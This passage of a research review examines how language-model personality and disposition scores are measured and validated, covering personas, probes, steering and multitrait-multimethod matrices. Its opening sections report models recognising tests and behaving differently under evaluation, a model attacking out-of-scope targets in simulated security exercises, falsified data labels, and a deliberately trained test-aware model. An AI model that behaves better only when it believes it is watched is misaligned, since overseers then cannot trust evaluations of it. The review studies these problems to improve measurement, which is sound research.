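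According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. OpenAI's coding data are consistent with this. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol (34 against 73), and about 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unstated awareness could, and the totals are small.

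The effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so a single awareness rate can't be used to correct for it. Nayan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that only one of 15 correlations between their measures of recognition, behaviour and internal signals was significant.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in simulated security exercises and often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that the setting is fake, the test exaggerates the danger. Apollo's tests may instead understate it. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo declined to treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because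 the model so often recognised the test.

These experiments concern harmful requests and misconduct. They do not show whether recognising a test makes a model's advice less impulsive or its manner more agreeable.

### Choices without a right answer

Wang and colleagues, who had models choose tasks and then carry them out, argue that awareness of being tested matters less in their study because there is no obvious right answer. This fits a finding cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. But capability tests do have right answers, so the difference may depend on whether one answer looks more respectable than another.

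On that reading, the argument holds for only some of the choices. Choosing to convert temperatures or write metaphors would not impress an assessor, but a model could choose a question with an unwelcome answer in order to appear honest. Splitting a lottery prize also has no correct answer, yet ChatGPT-5.5 always gave the whole prize to charity when the decision was its own.

An experiment with the sycophancy task, one of the laboratory tasks, counts more directly against the argument. The task's dilemmas have no correct answer, but models gave way to the user far less often after a Big Five questionnaire, so the lack of a correct answer didn't keep their choices stable. The questionnaire may have worked by priming the models rather than by revealing that they were being tested.

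Wang and colleagues could test their claim by offering the same pairs of tasks once as a preference study and once as a queue in an ordinary work tool. If the rankings match, and a probe confirms that the model is less likely to recognise the work queue as a test, their claim would be much stronger. Until then, the claim is plausible for dull tasks but doubtful for tasks that reflect on the model's character.

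### Whose score it is

The instruction to appear ruthless in effect assigns a persona, as do many studies that report trait scores for models. The score could then reflect the model, the character, or the wording of the character's description. Separating these effects requires several models, several characters and several descriptions. In this invented example, two models play two characters in a risk task scored from 1 to 5.

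| Model | Accountant | Stunt performer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Both models take more risks when playing the stunt performer, so the persona accounts for some of the score. The models' average scores are nearly equal, at 3.0 and 3.2. They differ most in how much a persona changes their scores, which is itself a disposition that a single score can't measure. Testing several descriptions of the stunt performer would show how much the results depend on the wording.

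The method of assigning a persona also affects how safely a model behaves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave models the same Big Five profiles by prompting and by steering, then measured how often their replies were unsafe. Which method left a model less safe depended on the model. With prompting, the personas ranked similarly for safety across models, but that ranking didn't predict the ranking under steering.

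A claim that an "agreeable persona" is safe is therefore incomplete unless it states whether the persona was produced by prompting or steering. A prompt describes an agreeable person, and the model has to interpret that description. Steering uses no description, but it can change other traits too, because trait directions overlap. Prompted personas fall in a similar order across models, which suggests that those results depend heavily on how models in general interpret the descriptions and reveal less about how models differ.

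The problem remains without an assigned persona, because the default assistant is also a character that training produced, and a long emotional conversation can move a model away from it. System prompts also change the model's character, as in the card and sycophancy tasks, where the models played study participants. Someone choosing an assistant for a clinic should test it with the clinic's own system prompt, since a score obtained with another prompt may not apply.

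### Whether internal measures are less exposed

A model can't change a probe reading merely by writing a more flattering answer. But the reading depends on the model's activations, which change with the situation. Gemma's preference probe, for example, favoured harmful replies when the model played a cruel character. Similarly, if a model is more careful because it recognises a test, an accurate probe should register the extra care, and the reading would overstate how careful the model is in ordinary use.

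The evidence for internal methods is better when researchers use them to detect or reduce the effect of a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its activations during a test made it behave as it did with real users. The researchers had trained the difference into the model, so they knew how it should behave once corrected. Nobody knows this for a commercial assistant. If adjusting its activations makes its behaviour worse, the change could be revealing how it usually behaves or disrupting the network.

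Probes for awareness can also detect something other than awareness. Nayan and colleagues cite Devbunova (2026), which found that probes trained to separate benchmark questions from chats mostly track the prompt's format. Heidari and colleagues reduced this risk by building their direction from matched pairs, but they still tested it on benchmark questions and chats that differ in topic, style and length.

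The same pairs would be a simple way to check trait probes. Researchers could take an extraversion reading while a model handles a task for a real user and another while it handles the same task for an evaluator. The difference between the two readings would show how much of the score depends on the test. Frising and Balcells, who built the Big Five probes, didn't report this comparison.

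## What each method is checked against, and whether the methods agree

The table compares the six alternatives to the questionnaire on the five points where a replacement can keep a questionnaire's assumptions.

| Method | Source of trait names | Easy to recognise as a test? | What the model contributes | How researchers score it | Usual outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks | Research on people | Yes, and some prompts announce a study | A choice without consequences | Fixed formula | Self-reports, findings about people |
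| Fixed-option tests | Human inventories | Yes, from the lettered options | A stated choice | Key written in advance | Expert labels, self-reports, benchmarks |
| Advice scenarios | Human inventories | Less so, since items look like user messages | Advice to someone else | Judge matches the reply to an action, or reply probabilities | People's answers to the same items |
| Observer ratings | Human inventories or lists of model behaviour | Not when the text comes from real users | Ordinary replies | People or LLM judges | Other raters |
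| Acted-on choices | None, until researchers interpret the pattern | Partly, since prompts ask for a preference | A choice that it then carries out | Statistical model of the choices | Other choices by the same model |
| Internal directions | Mostly written trait descriptions | Depends on the text it processes | Activations | Projection onto a direction | Judge ratings, sometimes held-out choices |

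Methods rarely combine fixed scoring with free answers, because free text needs a rater. Internal directions seem to avoid this trade-off because the score is calculated, but a judge has often picked the examples used to define the direction.

The last column is the weakest. Researchers mostly check a score against opinions, self-reports or more items of the same kind. Almost none compare it with how the same assistant behaves when real users give it tasks.

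### Where the chains of validation end

The check on Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector is circular, because one judge used the same definition to select the examples and to rate the steered replies. They acknowledge the risk and suggest using human raters or a different judge.

Checking a method against human ratings may still leave it dependent on what models say about themselves. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, people and LLM judges rated replies on statements about five factors derived from models' answers to a questionnaire. A vector validated with those judges would depend indirectly on people's ratings, and so on factors that came from self-reports. The human ratings still add information, because a person who reads a reply can disagree with the model's self-description, and in this study people often did.

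In the same study, whether models seem to describe their own guardedness accurately also depends on the criterion. Their self-reports correlated moderately, at +0.39, with a count of refusal phrases in their replies, but at −0.14 with people's ratings of their guardedness. Contreras treated the count as invalid because it correlated at −0.42 with the human ratings.

Discarding the count was reasonable, because a phrase such as "I can't" may also appear in a helpful reply, and the interval around +0.39 includes zero. Recording whether each reply did what the user asked would be a more reliable check.

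Other chains end in something the model did. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector changed how much money the model gave away, and a dollar amount can be read from a reply without assuming anything about altruism. Gilg and colleagues tested their preference probe on choices they hadn't used to train it. Such a check can show that a score predicts an act, but not which trait the act expresses. For example, the card task records how many cards a model turns over, but the label "risk-taking" comes from research on people.

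Tests built from human inventories also depend on trait words, but through people's self-reports. *ActTraitBench* kept scenarios whose scores agreed with those self-reports, and *Value Portrait* tagged its replies in a similar way. This check is less circular than the one for the forgiveness vector, because people's self-reports have some record of predicting what people do.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* adds a cross-validation of the *Value Portrait* tags. The researchers used four fifths of the participants to work out which replies went with which traits, tested the result on the remaining fifth, and rotated the groups. The held-out participants identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles. The link between replies and traits holds among people, but these data can't show that a model that favours the same replies has the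 same trait.

### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate agreement that comes from a trait from agreement that comes from a method. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table, the multitrait–multimethod matrix. Scores for the same trait from different methods should:

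- correlate clearly above zero;
- correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from different methods;
- correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method.

The first condition is convergent validity. The other two concern discriminant validity, the extent to which a measure of one trait doesn't also pick up another.

In the invented example below, a researcher scores many models on agreeableness and caution, two traits that are unrelated. The methods are two questionnaires and a record of conduct. Every questionnaire item is forward-keyed, so a habit of agreeing raises all the questionnaire scores:

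questionnaire score = 0.4 × trait + 0.8 × habit of agreeing + error

conduct score = 0.75 × trait + error

The traits, the habit and the errors are independent of one another. The traits and the habit each have a variance of 1, and the errors are just large enough to give every score a variance of 1. The correlation between two scores is then the sum of the products of their weights on each trait or habit they share.

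| | First questionnaire: agreeable | First questionnaire: cautious | Second questionnaire: agreeable | Second questionnaire: cautious | Conduct: agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First questionnaire: cautious | 0.64 | | | | |
| Second questionnaire: agreeable | **0.80** | 0.64 | | | |
| Second questionnaire: cautious | 0.64 | **0.80** | 0.64 | | |
| Conduct: agreeable | **0.30** | 0.00 | **0.30** | 0.00 | |
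| Conduct: cautious | 0.00 | **0.30** | 0.00 | **0.30** | 0.00 |

The bold numbers are correlations between different methods' measurements of the same trait. The two questionnaires' agreeableness scores correlate at 0.80, but the trait contributes only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of that. The habit of agreeing contributes the other 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Someone who looked only at the 0.80 would wrongly conclude that both questionnaires measure agreeableness well.

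Elsewhere in the matrix, agreeableness on one questionnaire correlates at 0.64 with caution on the other, although the traits are unrelated. Questionnaire agreeableness correlates at only 0.30 with agreeable conduct, less than half the correlation between agreeableness and caution within a single questionnaire.

The size of the difference matters too. The two invented questionnaires would pass a test that only requires the same-trait correlation (0.80) to exceed the different-trait correlation (0.64), even though the habit produces four fifths of their agreement. Serapio-García and colleagues, who applied the matrix to models, required the same-trait correlation to exceed the different-trait correlations by more than 0.40 on average. The invented questionnaires would fail this stricter test because their difference is only 0.16.

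A habit of giving flattering answers is easier to miss, because it raises agreeableness scores and lowers neuroticism scores. This makes the correlation between the two traits strongly negative, so researchers should compare the absolute values of the correlations.

Serapio-García and colleagues used two questionnaires as their methods, so their comparisons can also miss a bias that both questionnaires share. If training makes some models describe themselves as more curious than they act, that bias raises only the correlation between the two curiosity scales. The questionnaires would then pass every comparison, and only a measure of behavior would reveal the bias.

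The shared method can also be a habit common to language models. Contreras tested for this with an inequality. Suppose one underlying quality determines self-reports, judge ratings and human ratings of responsiveness, with weights a, b and c between 0 and 1. The correlation is then ab between self-reports and judge ratings, bc between judge and human ratings, and ac between self-reports and human ratings. Since b² can't exceed 1, ac must be at least as large as ab × bc.

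In the published correlations, ab × bc is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, while ac is 0.18. The interval around this difference includes zero, so the test is inconclusive.

Researchers rarely run discriminant tests on internal directions, although vectors for different traits often overlap. Sun and Zhang ran a version of this test by comparing their altruism vector with a second vector for expecting altruism from others. When the model predicted another player's gift, steering with the expectation vector changed its predictions more than steering with the altruism vector did. The model therefore seems to represent its own generosity and other players' generosity at least partly separately.

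### Studies that use several methods

One of the fullest matrices for language models is in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of models assigned to play a particular user. The researchers scored 275 personas on six narrow traits, such as assertiveness and productiveness. Of these, 75 were famous people or fictional characters, and the other 200 each came from one real conversation with a chatbot.

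Each persona rated itself on 18 statements, chose between actions in 30 everyday situations, and answered 18 open questions that an LLM judge scored. The open questions asked the persona to recount concrete behaviour, so the answers were also self-reports, though more detailed than ratings.

Scores for the same trait from different methods agreed with each other more than with scores for other traits in 63% to 75% of the tests, depending on where the personas came from. A response style that moved all six traits together wouldn't produce this separation. But the two traits in the invented questionnaires also stay separate when most of the agreement comes from a habit, so the pass rate doesn't show how much of the agreement is due to the traits.

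For the 75 well-known personas, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the results with personality scores from votes on a fan website. When the prompt contained only samples of the character's dialogue, the scores from scenarios and open questions correlated with the persona's self-report at 0.65 to 0.78, depending on the model, but with the fans' scores at only 0.47 to 0.55. The model seems to have portrayed each character the same way in every format, whether or not the portrayal was accurate. Zhang and colleagues point out that the fans' votes are also coarse and noisy, which would lower the correlations with the fans' scores, and that they can't separate the two explanations.

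The next table adds results from other studies that scored the same models or personas in more than one way.

| Methods compared | What the correlation compares | Correlation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Big Five questionnaires | Traits within a model | 0.77 | *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* |
| Big Five questionnaires and reply probabilities | Traits within a model | 0.11 and 0.26 | *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* |
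| Big Five questionnaire and laboratory tasks | Runs of one model | At most 0.07 | Kocielnik and colleagues |
| Questionnaire and police scenarios | Personas | 0.25 to 0.35 | Yost and colleagues |
| Questionnaire and everyday scenarios | Personas | 0.69 to 0.80 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Questionnaire and judged answers | Personas | 0.59 to 0.71 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Self-report and human ratings | 25 models | 0.09 | Contreras |
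| Self-report and LLM judges | 25 models | 0.13 | Contreras |
| Human ratings and LLM judges | 25 models | 0.51 | Contreras |

These correlations can't be used to rank the methods, because the correlations don't all measure the same thing. Someone choosing between assistants needs to know whether a model that scores higher than others on one method also scores higher on another. Only the last three rows compare default models with one another, and of those, only the correlation between people's ratings and LLM judges' ratings is clearly above zero. Even that correlation is little evidence that the models would compare the same way in different situations, since the people and the judges rated the same replies.

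The highest correlations come from measures that share a format or a persona description. Zhang and colleagues found much higher correlations than Yost and colleagues, although both teams compared questionnaires with scenarios for assigned personas. The format of the scenarios may explain some of the difference, because each of Zhang and colleagues' options is scored on one trait, whereas Yost and colleagues' police scenarios require a choice among six traits.

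The content of the persona description also matters. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* found that prompts giving a model only demographic details shifted its questionnaire answers in the direction found in real people, but did not shift its reply probabilities that way. A questionnaire asks directly about the characteristics people associate with an age or a gender, while a request for advice may give the model no reason to use them.

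### Poor measurement or narrow dispositions

When two methods disagree, at least one may be measuring badly, or both may be accurate and the model may act differently in the situations they test. More data would help only in the first case.

Contreras's human ratings of verbosity are an example of noisy measurement. Each model had a median of 37 ratings, and the reliability of its average was only 0.31. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how many times more ratings would raise the reliability from r to a target t:

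k = t(1 − r) / [r(1 − t)]

For a target of 0.8, k is (0.8 × 0.69)/(0.31 × 0.2), or about 8.9. The study would have needed about 330 ratings per model, assuming the new ratings were as good as the old ones. Correcting a shared bias would require a different kind of rater or balanced keying rather than more ratings.

The best evidence for narrow dispositions comes from Liu and colleagues, who measured 20 behavioural patterns in four settings: the model chose for itself, advised a user about daily life, advised on a task, or carried out the task. Within a setting, two halves of the scenarios gave nearly the same profile, with an estimated reliability of 0.96 for the full set. Profiles from the two advice settings correlated at 0.89, but profiles from the model's own choices and from carrying out tasks correlated at only 0.63. Correcting for unreliability raises this to 0.63/0.96, or about 0.66,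 so random noise explains very little of the difference between those two profiles.

This doesn't prove that each model has separate dispositions for separate settings. The correlation compares patterns within a model, and every model's profile will change between the settings if the organised option is more sensible in the task scenarios than in the first-person ones. Researchers would need to show that the models' ranking changes, for example that the most organised model in tasks is only average when it chooses for itself.

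The sycophancy results of Kocielnik and colleagues also look systematic. The correlation between behaviour in shared and separate conversations is near zero on average, but it is as low as −0.96 for Qwen3 235B and −0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, so it can't produce values like these. The scoring probably exaggerates them, though, because a choice gets a higher score if it fits the policy the model rated.

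The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed in 1995 that part of what is stable in a person is how their behavior changes with the situation. Someone might, for example, be consistently friendly with colleagues but curt with strangers. A model could be consistent in the same way if it reliably gave in to users in moral discussions but held to its answers about arithmetic. A single agreeableness score would average these behaviors and predict the model's behavior poorly in both settings.

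Researchers could tell the causes apart by using two kinds of test in each of two settings. For example, they could test models on both advice and task work, using fixed options and judged free text for each. If the tests disagree within a setting, the measurement needs improvement. If they agree within each setting but rank the models differently between settings, researchers should report a separate score for each setting instead of adding items to a general scale. A company that wants an assistant to carry out tasks should then use the task score.

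### Human trait names or new ones

If the behaviours grouped under a human trait don't correlate in models, researchers can keep the trait's name for a narrower behaviour or look for other dimensions. One reason to keep human names is to compare models with people. Taubenfeld and colleagues could compare models' impulsive advice with human preferences because people had judged the same scenarios. Researchers can also test predictions based on human traits, such as that agreeable respondents conform more. Yost and colleagues chose the HEXACO traits partly because honesty-humility often predicts ethical decisions in people, but they interpret the scores as behavioural tendencies, not human personality.

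That record may not hold for models, so the prediction about honesty has to be tested again in them. In Yost and colleagues' own data, personas that chose the honest option more often did worse on TruthfulQA. Familiar trait names can also mislead readers, who may assume that a "conscientious" model will check its work.

The case for new names is that assistants differ in ways that human inventories don't cover, such as how often they refuse harmless requests or add disclaimers. None of Contreras's five factors was reliably linked to the Big Five, so a Big Five profile could leave out much of what a user would notice.

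His new scales also barely predicted how people rated the models, which is a reason not to expect too much from new names. His factors describe how models answer questions about themselves, so they aren't yet dimensions of behaviour.

Contreras settled on five factors after comparing solutions with five to nine. A standard procedure for choosing the number suggested 19, but he thought these included too many small artefacts of method. Factors found in data can also depend on which models the researcher tests. When Contreras removed OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original was only 0.61, where 0.95 or more counts as the same factor. The other factors were more stable. A scale for a behaviour such as unnecessary refusal could also have little left to measure if developers trained that behaviour out of their models.

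Some researchers keep the human source but use narrower traits. Liu and colleagues define organisation by two concrete ways of acting, such as sorting things first or arranging them as the need arises. Zhang and colleagues use narrow facets instead of the broad Big Five traits and leave out facets that seldom come up in chat, such as sensitivity to art.

It seems best to start by naming a score after the specific behaviour it measures, because readers can then check what the score refers to. A broader name is justified once several such behaviours correlate across models and across methods. Comparing models with people is justified only if people have taken the same test.

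Researchers could also compare human trait names directly with model-specific ones. They could score the same default assistants on both sets of traits, using questionnaires, human ratings and records of completed work, and compare the two matrices. They would need more models than most studies have used. Contreras estimates that about 50 models are needed to reliably confirm a correlation of 0.40.
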